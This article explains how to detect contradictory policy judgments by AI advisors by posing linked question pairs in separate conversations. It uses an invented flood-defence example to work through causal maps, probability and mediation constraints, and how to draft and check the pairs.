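# Detecting Inconsistent Policy Judgments in AI Advisors Across Closely Related Questions

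## What it means for policy judgments to contradict each other

An AI policy advisor is an AI model used to judge, rank or predict the effects of public policies. Often nobody can check its answers directly, because the outcome is years away or the government will try only one of the options. An evaluator can still ask the model several related questions and check whether the answers could all be true. If they couldn't, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer.

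Suppose a town on a river that occasionally floods, sometimes killing people, is considering a higher levee and a system that warns residents to leave before the water comes. An official in the public works office asks an AI advisor about the levee. The advisor strongly supports it as a way to save lives and estimates its effects. The next day, a colleague in the emergency office opens a new conversation with the same advisor and asks about the warning system. The advisor dismisses it as a minor help, again giving estimates. Nobody compares the two sets of estimates, which imply that each measure would prevent the same number of deaths.

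Each answer seems reasonable on its own, but the two verdicts do not fit the estimates behind them. If both verdicts are based on saving lives, an advisor that expects the two measures to save equal numbers of lives should not praise one and dismiss the other. There may be a good reason for the difference. The levee also protects houses, for instance, and the warning system may cost more to keep running. Until someone has looked for such reasons, the town has found only an apparent contradiction.

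### Who asks AI models for policy advice

The town is invented, but politicians and officials do consult AI models about policy. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Their most common use was background research on policies and issues, at 42%. These figures don't measure how much a chatbot's view influenced any particular decision, but some politicians have been fairly open about what they ask.

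*AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) reported that the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, often turns to tools such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for a "second opinion", asking what others have done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. After criticism at home, a spokesman said that no sensitive information goes into the tools and that the use concerns "general considerations", according to the news agency UNN. That reassurance covers leaks but not the quality of the second opinions.

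The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes US Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama talking to ChatGPT on long drives about Medicare and Medicaid, the country's two large public health insurance programmes. "You don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct," Tuberville said, but he thought the answers put a person on the right path. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, uses AI to research policy and write legislation. House of Representatives rules prohibit members and staff from, for example, entering constituents' information into a chatbot or letting one finalise a bill. The newspaper's account of those rules includes no restriction on asking a chatbot which policy is better.

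Outsiders rarely see the questions that government officials ask chatbots. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describes two attempts to obtain them. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with AI chatbots to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. In Britain, the magazine *New Scientist* obtained a list of seven questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT, including why small and medium businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious". Outsiders can therefore seldom compare one conversation with another, and a contradiction like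 the town's could go unnoticed if it arose between two offices.

Much government use of AI produces work that people can check against existing text. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that a British tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses on water reform into themes in around two hours, by the government's account, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. The experts could read the responses, but an official checking a forecast of how many lives a levee will save has no comparable source to consult.

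### The terms, applied to the town

An *intervention* is a measure a government takes to change an outcome. The town is considering two interventions, the higher levee and the warning system, and the outcome it wants to change is flood deaths.

A *causal map* can help show how questions about the two are related. It is a diagram of which factors affect which, from the interventions through intermediate steps to the risk. A very small map for the town has two branches.

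- Higher levee → less water in the streets → fewer deaths
- Warning system → fewer people in the streets when the water comes → fewer deaths

The middle step in each branch is a *mediator*, a factor through which an intervention affects the risk. The levee works by holding back water, and the warning system works by getting people to leave. Someone who knows the mediators can ask the advisor about them separately. For example, they can ask how many residents would leave after hearing a warning, then check whether the answer fits what the advisor expects the warning system to achieve.

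The two branches end in the same place and start from the same facts: how often the river floods, and how many people a flood would kill if the town had neither the levee nor the warning system. Estimates of the lives saved by either measure depend on these facts, which are the same on the day the emergency office asks as on the day before. This is the *shared causal structure* of the two questions, meaning what they have in common because their answers depend on the same part of a causal map.

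Shared structure between questions creates a *consistency constraint*, a relation that their answers must satisfy to express one coherent view. For example, estimates for the levee and the warning system must assume the same flood risk, because both concern the same town. A second constraint ties verdicts to estimates. If only lives saved count, and the advisor expects both measures to save the same number, it cannot rate one far above the other. The condition that only lives saved count is important, since people usually care about more than one thing when they choose between policies.

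A *question pair* is two questions linked by a consistency constraint, which the evaluator puts to the advisor in separate conversations. If both were asked in the same conversation, the model could see its earlier answer and make the later one match. Agreement would then show only that the model can stay consistent within a conversation, not that it has a single view of the underlying policy issue. Separate conversations are also closer to how two offices would use such a tool.

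Two questions on the same subject make a pair only if an answer to one constrains the answer to the other, because otherwise the answers cannot contradict each other. Whether a town should raise its levee and whether it should compensate the owners of flooded cellars are both questions about flooding, but most answers to one are compatible with most answers to the other.

### Four things people call inconsistency

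People call AI models "inconsistent" in at least four senses, which differ in what the evaluator changes between questions.

1. Nothing changes. The evaluator asks twice, in identical words, how many deaths a higher levee would prevent and gets two different figures. Models usually choose their words partly by chance, so some variation of this kind is normal.
2. The wording changes and the meaning does not. "Should the town raise its levee?" becomes "Would a higher flood bank be a good idea for the town?"
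3. The form of the answer changes. The advisor gives each measure a score out of ten, and later has to pick one of the two outright. If it scores the levee higher and picks the warning system, it has given the same judgment in two forms that disagree.
4. The question itself changes, to a different one whose answer the first answer constrains. The evaluator asks about the levee in one conversation and the warning system in another.

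The subject here is contradictions between answers to different but linked questions. The other three matter because they can produce something that looks the same. Suppose the advisor, asked about the levee twenty times, would be lukewarm in half of its answers and enthusiastic in the rest. Its praise for the levee might then clash with its dismissal of the warning system only because the public works office happened to get an enthusiastic answer. Or suppose one office asked about "protecting families" and the other about "paying for sirens". The difference in verdicts might then come from the phrasing and disappear if both offices used the same neutral words.

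AlgorithmWatch's small experiments show how much a change of framing can alter an answer. The researchers had a model draft replies to two emails about AI regulation and state in each reply which position the evidence supported better. One email came from the office of a centre-left German politician, the other from that of the centre-right leader Friedrich Merz. The model told the first office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the second that it favoured caution against sweeping regulation, both times with "medium" confidence. AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But one email was worried about market concentration and the other about compliance costs, so the test cannot separate the effect of the name from that of the framing. The researchers also say that the pattern was not universal. Still, the question about the evidence was the same in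 both emails, so the two verdicts cannot both be correct. By the list above, this is a wording effect. An evaluator who let each office in the town write its own question could easily mistake a similar effect for a contradiction about floods.

It is not always clear whether a change in wording creates a new question. In another of these tests, the researchers asked the model to rate an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1, and changed only the organisation it was attributed to. The rating was 0.78 when the source was a university economics institute and 0.58 when it was the Swiss Energy Foundation. The model's explanation was that the foundation has long opposed nuclear power, which made the attribution implausible. The source of an argument can be a fair reason to trust it more or less, so the two prompts arguably asked different questions. AlgorithmWatch still finds the reasoning odd,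 since many people would be more impressed by an argument from someone who usually takes the other side.

Milder kinds of inconsistency are more common on some topics than others. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) describes a study in which Jared Moore, Diyi Yang and colleagues asked several models 8,000 questions on 300 topics, with rewordings, related questions within a topic, and translations into Chinese, German and Japanese. Large models were mostly consistent, sometimes more so than the human participants, but they were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. The models are now old, but the finding is a reason for care with policy questions, since many of them are controversial.

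Moore also argues that perfect consistency is often undesirable, because a model should reflect a range of views on contested questions of value. That seems right for some of the town's decisions, such as how to divide spending between protecting houses and protecting lives. But how many people a flood would kill is a question of fact, and an advisor cannot reasonably change its assumptions about the river depending on which measure someone asks about.

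### Why check consistency when nobody knows the answer

Sometimes a model's answers can be checked against an answer key. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models 15 Romanian law proposals, had each model write the likely official justification, and compared the results with the real ones. Another AI model scored how closely they matched, out of five. The three best models averaged just over 4.6 and the three weakest between 3.75 and 4.00. The comparison also showed that the models produced plausible but unfounded reasons for politically unusual proposals. The official justifications contain only the proposers' stated reasons, so comparing against them doesn't test whether any of the laws would work.

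The town is poorly placed to check an answer to that sort of question. It may wait decades for a serious flood, and if it builds the levee, it will never observe the same flood without one. It can't rely on the advisor's reputation either. Lucau and Voicu point out that a politician can look into a human advisor's track record and affiliations but cannot inspect the training that shaped a model's answers.

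A consistency check can detect an error without anyone knowing the truth about the river. It requires only the ability to put questions to the model, because if two answers are incompatible, at least one must be wrong. Lukas Fluri and colleagues built their consistency checks for AI models on this reasoning. The check does not show where the error lies. The levee may deserve less praise, the warning system may deserve more, or one of the estimates may be off even though the verdicts were sensible. The town would have to look further before acting on any of the answers.

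Passing the check proves far less than failing it, because compatible answers can both be wrong. An advisor might assume in every conversation that floods in the town are much deadlier than they are. Its estimates for the levee and the warning system would then be consistent with each other, but both measures would look better than they should. An advisor that called every measure "moderately useful" would also rarely contradict itself, but the town would learn nothing from it.

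## Working out what the answers must satisfy

The contradiction between the town's two verdicts was easy to state because both sets of estimates came to the same number of deaths. Answers are often harder to compare. One may give a percentage and the other a number of lives, or one may describe how a levee affects the water while the other describes how a siren affects people. So the evaluator has to work out what a coherent set of answers would look like before asking any questions, which requires attaching quantities to the causal map.

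### From the topic to a map, and from the map to an equation

It is easiest to draw the map backwards from the outcome, which here is the number of people who die in floods over a fixed period, say the next ten years. Nobody dies unless the river overtops the levee, people live where the water then goes, and some of them fail to escape it. That gives three quantities:

- p, the chance that the river overtops the levee within the ten years
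- n, the number of people who live in the area it would flood
- f, the share of those people who would die

The expected number of deaths, D, is the product of the three: D = p × n × f. If p = 0.2, n = 1,000 and f = 0.01, then D = 2. "Expected" has its statistical meaning here, an average over everything that might happen. Most likely there is no flood and nobody dies, but there is a one-in-five chance of a flood that kills about ten people. (All of the town's figures are made up to show the arithmetic.)

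An arrow then runs from each intervention to the quantity it changes. The higher levee lowers p. The warning system lowers f, since people who leave in time still live in the area but don't drown there. Neither measure changes n, though a ban on building near the river would.

Any two questions whose answers depend on the same p, n or f are now candidates for a question pair, and the equation gives the relation between their answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) builds its checks in much the same way, but only from logical relations between the questions. A causal map also supplies relations that don't follow from logic alone.

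### Seeing a policy adopted and imposing it

An arrow on the map represents the effect of an intervention. "Warning system → fewer people in the streets" means that installing a warning system would keep people off the streets during a flood. A tendency for towns with warning systems to have emptier streets during floods is not enough to justify the arrow, because it could have other causes.

Balke and Pearl (2013) illustrate the difference with taxes in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*. Governments raise and lower taxes in response to economic conditions and political pressure, so what followed past tax rises partly reflects the conditions that prompted them. Someone who estimates the effect of a new tax rise directly from the old data will confuse the effect of the tax with the effect of those conditions.

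Balke and Pearl use a firing squad as another of their examples to show how they separate observing something from bringing it about. A captain either signals or doesn't, and the riflemen, one of whom is Bob, fire if and only if the captain signals. An onlooker who sees that Bob has not fired can infer that there was no signal and that the prisoner is alive. Forcing Bob not to fire doesn't support that inference, because the captain may still have signalled, in which case the other riflemen will have fired. To work out the effect of an intervention, Balke and Pearl replace the rule that normally settles the variable (Bob fires on the signal) with the imposed value and leave the rest of the model alone. On the diagram, this removes every arrow into the variable and keeps the arrows out of it. Pearl writes P(A given B) for the chance of A if one observes B, and P(A given do(B)) for the chance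 of A if somebody brings B about.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gives an invented example small enough to check by hand. Technicians charged 500 batteries either slowly or fast, and mostly used slow charging on batteries from a newer production line, which held up better under slow charging. Of the slow-charged batteries, 59.8% kept more than 80% of their capacity. If the technicians had charged every battery slowly, the figure would have been 52.6%. This is the average of the success rates of slow charging on the two lines (20.4% on the older, 78.1% on the newer), weighted by each line's share of all 500 batteries rather than its share of the slow-charged ones. Statisticians call this calculation back-door adjustment.

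Potash put questions of this kind to seven current models, asking in separate calls for the imposed probability and for the ingredients of the sum. Almost every direct answer matched the figure implied by the model's own ingredients. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each gave one wrong direct answer, on the same item, although their ingredients were exactly right. Both gave exactly the observed rate instead of the imposed one (67.35% instead of 60.5%, and 37.5% instead of 27.5%). The models were given every count in these questions, and the wording made it explicit that somebody was imposing the treatment. Policy questions usually don't include the counts or make the imposition explicit.

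"How likely is a war if the president orders a no-fly zone?" could be about the effect of the order alone, or also about what the order would reveal. The blogger Dynomight uses a similar example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* to criticize futarchy, a proposal to choose policies by betting on their outcomes. Bets on nuclear war if Donald Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine would reflect the danger of the zone itself, but also what the order would reveal about his mood and what else he might do. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, makes the point with a common cause. In its example, whether Kim Jong-Un still led North Korea affected both Hillary Clinton's chances of election and the risk of a nuclear attack. This linked the two in the betting without showing how electing her would affect the risk.

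Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy, replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, on Overcoming Bias, that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. A decision made by coin toss reveals nothing about anyone's mood. Whether or not this works for betting markets, an evaluator can use the same method by asking the advisor to suppose that a national lottery has awarded the town a warning system.

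Suppose the advisor gives a probability of 0.6 that the council will buy a flood warning system. It puts the probability that most residents would get out of the next flood in time at 0.9 if the council buys one, 0.4 if the council doesn't, and 0.75 if the council is given one by lottery. The 0.9 and the 0.75 can be consistent, because a council that chooses to buy a warning system probably runs evacuation drills too.

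The two figures still constrain each other. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives limits that hold under any causal map. In the 60% of futures where the council would have bought the system anyway, imposing it changes nothing, so the good outcome follows in 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of all futures and fails in 0.06. In the remaining 40%, the good outcome could follow in any share of cases, so the answer for the imposed system must lie between 0.54 and 0.94. An answer of 0.75 is within this range, but 0.5 would be too low. This assumes only that a system imposed on a council works as well as one it chose.

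### Two measures against one flood risk

Suppose each measure halves one factor in the earlier formula, D = p × n × f. The higher levee alone cuts p from 0.2 to 0.1, which lowers expected deaths from 2 to 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 1. The warning system alone cuts f from 0.01 to 0.005, which also lowers expected deaths from 2 to 1.

With both the higher levee and the warning system in place, D = 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.005 = 0.5. Together they prevent 1.5 deaths, rather than the 2 we would get by adding their separate savings. A warning system saves people only in floods that happen, and the higher levee prevents half of those. The warning system prevents one death in a town without the higher levee and half a death in a town with it. An evaluator who expected the two savings to add up would wrongly judge a coherent advisor inconsistent.

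Now suppose the advisor answers in two separate conversations. It tells the public works office that the levee would halve flood deaths and save 1 life. It tells the emergency office that the warning system would halve flood deaths and save 0.2 lives. But halving the deaths saves 1 life only if 2 people would otherwise have died, and it saves 0.2 only if 0.4 would have. The size of the untreated risk that an answer presupposes is its *implied baseline*:

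implied baseline = lives saved ÷ proportional reduction in deaths

This is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 for the levee and 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 for the warning system. The same town cannot face both risks over the same ten years.

Some gaps between implied baselines don't indicate inconsistency. If the advisor had assumed that the levee would already be higher by the time the sirens were installed, its baseline for the sirens would be 1, and it would have estimated 0.5 lives saved. That assumption doesn't explain an answer of 0.2. A different time span might, because the chance of a flood within two years is roughly a fifth of the chance within ten, and a fifth of 2 is 0.4. So the question has to specify the period as well as the starting point. If the gap remains, the evaluator can ask about each factor separately, once in a conversation about the levee and once in a conversation about warnings. An advisor that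 puts the chance of overtopping at 0.2 in one and 0.04 in the other is giving inconsistent estimates of the river's flood risk.

### Direct and mediated effects

So far each measure has worked through a single factor, but a levee can also change how people behave. Residents behind a higher levee may feel safe and stay at home when they should leave. This adds a path to the map, from the higher levee through the residents' sense of safety to a larger share who die. If this raises f from 0.01 to 0.015, then D with the higher levee is 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.015 = 1.5, and the levee saves 0.5 lives instead of 1.

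Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines terms for breaking down such an effect. The *total effect* is the whole change the intervention produces, here a fall of 0.5 deaths. The *natural direct effect* is the change if the levee were raised but the residents stayed as wary as they are now. Deaths would fall from 2 to 1, an effect of −1. The *natural indirect effect* is the change if the levee stayed as it is but the residents became as careless as a higher one would make them. Deaths would rise from 2 to 0.2 × 1,000 × 0.015 = 3, an effect of +1.

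The direct and indirect effects sum to zero, but the total effect is −0.5, and all three figures are correct. The two parts add up to the total in linear models, where each effect is proportional to the change that causes it, but the flood equation multiplies its factors. Pearl shows that, in general, the total equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the *reverse* change. Here, the reverse change is giving the residents back their old wariness with the higher levee in place. That would lower deaths from 1.5 to 1, an effect of −0.5, so the total is −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5. An evaluator who asked an advisor for all three effects and required the two parts to sum to the total would flag correct answers as inconsistent.

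Questions about direct effects can also be ambiguous. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if we hold aspirin at the amount the patient takes without the drug, which is none, but it does have one if we hold aspirin at some fixed dose, which Pearl calls the *controlled* direct effect. Similarly, if the town's evacuation buses run only when the sirens sound, and many residents have no car, "What would the sirens achieve, leaving the buses aside?" could mean sirens without buses, or sirens in a town where buses run regardless. An advisor could give very different answers to these two questions without being inconsistent.

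### Constraints that need no causal map

A *strict constraint* follows from logic or probability theory alone. Four kinds are useful for policy questions.

- **Conjunction:** P(A) ≥ P(A and B). The chance that the council raises the levee is at least as large as the chance that it raises the levee and also installs sirens.
- **Complement:** P(A) + P(not A) = 1. If the advisor gives a 0.7 chance that the council will approve the levee this year, it must give 0.3 that the council won't.
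- **Total probability:** P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B). With the figures for the warning system, the overall chance that most residents get out in time has to be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70.
- **Transitive ranking:** if X > Y and Y > Z, then X > Z. An advisor that expects the levee to prevent more deaths than sirens, and sirens more than a leaflet campaign, must expect the levee to prevent more than the leaflets.

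*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) also uses conjunction as its example when explaining ACCoRD, a consistency benchmark with 18 constraint types. Paleka and colleagues include a lower limit for conjunctions among their rules: P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1. If the levee has a 0.8 chance of approval and the sirens 0.7, the chance of both is at least 0.5. An advisor that treats two popular measures as rivals for the same money may violate this lower limit while respecting the more familiar upper limit, that P(A and B) cannot exceed either P(A) or P(B).

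The law of total probability holds strictly only for forecasts of what the council will do. If the lottery answer replaces the observed one, the sum becomes 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.61, not 0.70, even though the advisor has done nothing wrong. The imposed figures fit the formula when adoption is what Tian and Pearl call *exogenous*. This means that the outcome that would follow from having the policy, or from not having it, doesn't depend on whether the council actually adopts it, and the drills break that condition.

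Rankings by a single number, such as expected deaths, must be transitive, but reasonable judgments about which policy is "better overall" can form a cycle when they use different standards. The levee might beat sirens on lives saved, sirens might beat a building ban on cost, and the ban might beat the levee because it spares the view of the river. The evaluator can require transitivity in these overall judgments only after getting the advisor to apply the same standard to every comparison.

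### Constraints that depend on the map

A *conditional constraint* holds only under stated assumptions about the causal map. In the formulas, D is expected deaths, S is lives saved, r is the proportional reduction in deaths, and M is the change in the mediator.

| Constraint | Formula | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| More against less of a measure | D(more) ≤ D(less) | A levee two metres higher leaves no more expected deaths than one that is one metre higher | More of the measure does no net harm |
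| Adding against removing | D(without) − D(with) is the same either way | Sirens added behind the higher levee save 0.5 lives, and scrapping them costs 0.5 | Everything else stays the same, and the measure leaves no lasting traces |
| Two measures, one mediator | S₁ ÷ M₁ = S₂ ÷ M₂ | Sirens get 500 people out and save 1 life, so volunteers knocking on doors who get 250 out save 0.5 | Neither measure works in any other way, and everyone who leaves was equally at risk |
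| Equal implied baselines | S₁ ÷ r₁ = S₂ ÷ r₂ | If halving deaths with a levee saves 1 life, halving them with sirens does too | Same outcome, people, period and starting point |

All four concern estimates. Carrying them over to verdicts also requires that only lives saved count.

For questions that compare more of a measure with less of it, Tian and Pearl offer a stronger assumption called *monotonicity*, under which the measure never turns a good outcome into a bad one for anybody. If a warning system can only help, the chance of a timely escape with an imposed system must be at least the overall chance of 0.70, which narrows the permitted range for the lottery question from 0.54–0.94 to 0.70–0.94. If the advisor answers 0.6, either its answers contradict each other or they reflect an assumption that warnings sometimes backfire, perhaps because people stop listening after a few false alarms.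 A follow-up question about false alarms would settle which explanation is right. Tian and Pearl point out that the inequality can also serve as a test of monotonicity itself, which is often the more useful reading for an evaluator.

An advisor can give different figures for adding and removing the same measure without contradicting itself. The sirens save 1 life in the town as it stands and 0.5 with a higher levee, so an advisor that says "installing them saves 1 life" and "removing them loses 0.5" may have assumed the current levee in the first answer and the higher one in the second. Even if both answers assume the same levee, the figures differ if the measure has a lasting effect. For example, residents who have practised leaving for twenty years will still know the way out after the sirens are removed.

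The mediator constraint is the most demanding of the four. *Comparative Causal Mediation and Relaxing the Assumption of No Mediator-Outcome Confounding* (Bansak, 2018) compares treatments by how much of their effect passes through a shared mediator. It describes two job-training programmes that raise employment equally, one mainly by motivating people to look for work and the other mainly by teaching them skills. An advisor can consistently expect the same total effect from both programmes but different effects on motivation. In the town, the volunteers might save as many lives as the sirens while moving half as many people, if the people they fetch are old and frail and would have been the most likely to drown.

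### When the map is wrong or disputed

A strict constraint is as reliable as arithmetic, but a conditional one is only as reliable as the map behind it. If the map is wrong, the evaluator will see contradictions that aren't there. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) uses a well-known philosophical example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and each would hit it. Stopping only one of them doesn't save the bottle, but stopping both does. Similarly, if a levee has two low points, raising only one prevents no deaths, because the water comes in through the other, but raising both may prevent them all. An evaluator whose map multiplies independent factors would wrongly judge those answers inconsistent.

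The obvious remedy is to derive the constraint from every map a reasonable expert might draw. If an advisor expects the levee and the warning system to each prevent 1 of 2 deaths, the number it should expect them to prevent together depends on how they interact.

| Causal map | Deaths prevented by both |
|---|---|
| The two measures work independently | 1.5 |
| Water that tops a higher levee comes too fast for warnings to help | 1 |
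| The levee protects one bank of the river and the warnings cover the other | 2 |

All three maps agree with the advisor's separate estimates, so an answer of 1 or 2 is not in itself a contradiction, and an answer between them could come from a mixture of the maps. An answer of 2.3 is impossible on any map, because only 2 people were going to die. An answer of 0.7 would require another map, in which the two measures interfere with each other.

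Alrajeh and colleagues suggest that a policymaker whose experts hold different causal models should give each model a probability based on how reliable its author seems. An evaluator could weight the three maps in the same way. If the weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an answer of 2 would conflict with maps whose weights total 0.9, and an answer of 1.5 with maps whose weights total 0.4. But these weights measure how surprising the answer is to the experts, and an advisor can coherently hold an unpopular view of levees. It is better to turn the disputed arrow into another question and ask the advisor, in a fresh conversation, whether warnings would work as well behind a higher levee. If the advisor says they would but still gives 1 for both measures together, it has contradicted its own map.

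Experts often disagree about only part of the map. Alrajeh and colleagues split models into pieces so that a policymaker can merge the parts on which experts agree, and an evaluator can use the same split to identify which constraints are safe to apply. The comparison of sirens with door-knocking, for instance, doesn't depend on what happens behind a higher levee. An incomplete map can also be useful. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) starts from limits that assume no causal structure, like those of Tian and Pearl, and tightens them by using what a partial diagram rules out.

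If the advisor draws the whole map, it isn't tested against somebody else's opinions, but the map may be poor. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) treats causal judgments from both models and people as noisy signals from imperfect experts, and lets a model's judgments count only where they don't contradict strong statistical evidence. The judgments may not even fit together into a possible map. In *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, Jahn and Janzing (2026) took seven national indicators, including income, sanitation and life expectancy, and asked several models about every pair, both whether one affects the other and whether something else affects both. They then checked whether each set of answers could come from a single map. That requires, among other things, that no chain of causes loops back on itself and that if A affects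 B and B affects C, then A affects C. Only one set passed, and it linked every indicator to every other, so it gives almost no information about the world.

Even the rule about chains assumes that effects along different paths never cancel exactly. If a higher levee halved the chance of a flood but made residents so careless that it doubled the share of them who die in one, D would stay at 2. An advisor could then truthfully say that the higher levee reduces floods, that floods kill people, and that the higher levee saves nobody.

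Jahn and Janzing prove that when pairwise causal claims come with numbers, some complete model always fits them, provided the claims are all linear and respect one causal order. They therefore ask how contrived that model has to be. In their example, three variables each have a correlation of 0.5 with the other two, and the claim is that the correlation in every pair comes entirely from one variable affecting the other. But the first variable affects both of the others, so it must produce some of the correlation between them, 0.125 by their calculation. The claims can all be true only if a hidden factor cancels exactly that amount. They count such a coincidence as evidence against the claims, though it is weaker evidence than a contradiction.

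## Writing and checking the question pairs

A consistency constraint relates quantities, but the questions are in ordinary language, and loose wording may leave those quantities unclear. If the advisor takes one question to be about the next twenty years and the other to be about the coming winter, its answers may break the constraint even though it hasn't contradicted itself. An evaluator can guard against this by writing each pair in six steps.

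1. Choose the constraint.
2. Draft the two questions, by filling in a template or asking a model to write them.
3. Remove every difference between the questions except the intended one.
4. Specify the outcome, the place, the period and the comparison policy, meaning what the town would do otherwise.
5. Ask a second model to look for a case in which the constraint fails.
6. Have a person approve or reject the pair.

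### Choosing a constraint and drafting the questions

Some constraints are easy to satisfy by luck, which is best noticed while writing the question pairs. Suppose an advisor compared the levee, the sirens and a leaflet campaign two at a time and picked each winner by tossing a coin. Only two of the eight possible sets of three verdicts are circular, so the advisor would satisfy transitivity three times out of four. If it drew random probabilities for "the council raises the levee" and "the council raises the levee and installs sirens", it would respect the conjunction rule half the time. It would almost never produce two equal implied baselines by chance.

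*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) has a test suite for transitivity, implication, negation and two forms of mutual exclusivity, and lists how informative each constraint is. The rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true excludes two of the four combinations of true and false. The rule that one statement implies another excludes only one, so an inconsistent model has fewer ways to break it. The most informative constraint isn't always the best choice, because some constraints leave more room for mistakes in writing the questions. The constraint on implied baselines does so because it depends on several conditions.

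A template for that constraint might begin "Suppose the town...", leave a gap for the measure, and then ask for the percentage reduction in deaths and the number of deaths prevented. The evaluator can fill the gap with levees, sirens or building bans. Since both questions come from the same sentence, a template prevents accidental differences in wording, but it doesn't ensure that the constraint makes sense for every measure. Uceda Sosa, Chang and colleagues, in *Conceptual Diagnostics for Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, propose generating tests automatically from hierarchies of concepts. For example, a rule that applies to all surgeons must also apply to cardiac surgeons.

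A model can write questions on subjects for which nobody has made a template, and Paleka and colleagues automate this step for their forecasting questions. The drafts usually need more editing, though. Asked for a pair about the town's two measures, a model might produce these:

- How many lives would a stronger levee save?
- How well would sirens protect vulnerable families from flash floods?

### Removing unwanted differences

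Only the measure should differ between those two questions, but the outcome, the people and the kind of flood differ as well. "Vulnerable families" may also evoke more sympathy than "lives". *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of language model benchmarks, recommends measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". For the town, the phenomenon is a change in the advisor's assumptions about the flood risk. If sympathy for families could also break the constraint, the pair measures that sympathy too.

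An advisor can read the same vague phrase differently in two conversations, because it may fill in whatever seems natural for each measure. Matching the wording is therefore not enough, but specifying four details prevents the most likely misreadings.

| Detail | What the advisor might assume if the questions leave it open |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Deaths for the levee, but deaths and injuries for the sirens |
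| Place | The whole valley for the levee, which may push water onto villages downstream, but only the town for the sirens |
| Period | The fifty years a levee might last, but the ten years before sirens need replacing |
| Comparison policy | The present levee for the higher levee, but police knocking on doors for the sirens |

The questions can also specify too much. If both gave the chance of a flood and the number of people it would kill, the advisor would only have to do arithmetic, as in Potash's questions about batteries. The questions should include the facts about the town that any expert would ask for but leave out the size of the flood risk, because the pair is meant to reveal what the advisor assumes about that risk.

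### Checking by model and by person

The second model receives the two questions and the proposed constraint, and must describe a situation in which a well-informed person would give answers that break the constraint. This is better than asking "Is this pair valid?", because a model can answer yes to that without checking carefully. Looking for a counterexample can expose hidden assumptions, such as the assumption that a levee won't make residents careless, and cases where one event only seems to include another.

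Some items also turn out unusable after the test has started. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) ran ten models through an automated series of consistency tests. When a model failed a preliminary step that a test depended on, the pipeline recorded the item as non-scoring for that model and did not replace it. Replacements would have given each model a different test. An automated verifier judged the results, with some manual review.

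Automatic checkers can look more reliable than they are. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) compared a checker with human raters on whether proposals written by models kept to the constraints in their briefs. The two agreed in 94.2% of 172 cases, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. These figures imply that one verdict was so common that chance alone would have produced about 93% agreement. Similarly, if 950 of 1,000 drafted pairs are sound, a checker that approves everything will agree with a careful reviewer 95% of the time and catch none of the 50 bad pairs. An evaluator can test for this by adding pairs with known faults and counting how many the checker catches.

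The person who gives final approval should try to answer both questions before looking at the constraint. This is the easiest way to notice that a question is unanswerable or that the natural answers violate the constraint. A person may also catch faults that both models missed because they share a misconception.

### Three pairs for the town

Each question below would start with the same two sentences: "A town has 1,000 residents living in the area its river would flood. It has a levee but no flood warning system."

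**Pair 1: equal implied baselines**

- "Suppose the town raises its levee by one metre on 1 January 2027. Compared with making no change, by what percentage would this reduce the expected number of flood deaths among these residents over the next ten years, and how many deaths would it prevent on average?"
- "Suppose the town installs warning sirens on 1 January 2027. Compared with making no change, by what percentage would this reduce the expected number of flood deaths among these residents over the next ten years, and how many deaths would it prevent on average?"

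Constraint: the number of deaths prevented, divided by the proportional reduction, is the same in both answers.

**Pair 2: a larger rise includes a smaller one**

- "What is the probability that the town council votes before 1 January 2028 to raise the levee by at least one metre?"
- "What is the probability that the town council votes before 1 January 2028 to raise the levee by at least two metres?"

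Constraint: the second probability is no higher than the first.

**Pair 3: more of a measure against less**

- "Suppose the town raises its levee by one metre on 1 January 2027. How many of these residents would die in the next flood that overtops it?"
- "Suppose the town raises its levee by two metres on 1 January 2027. How many of these residents would die in the next flood that overtops it?"

Constraint: the second number is no higher than the first.

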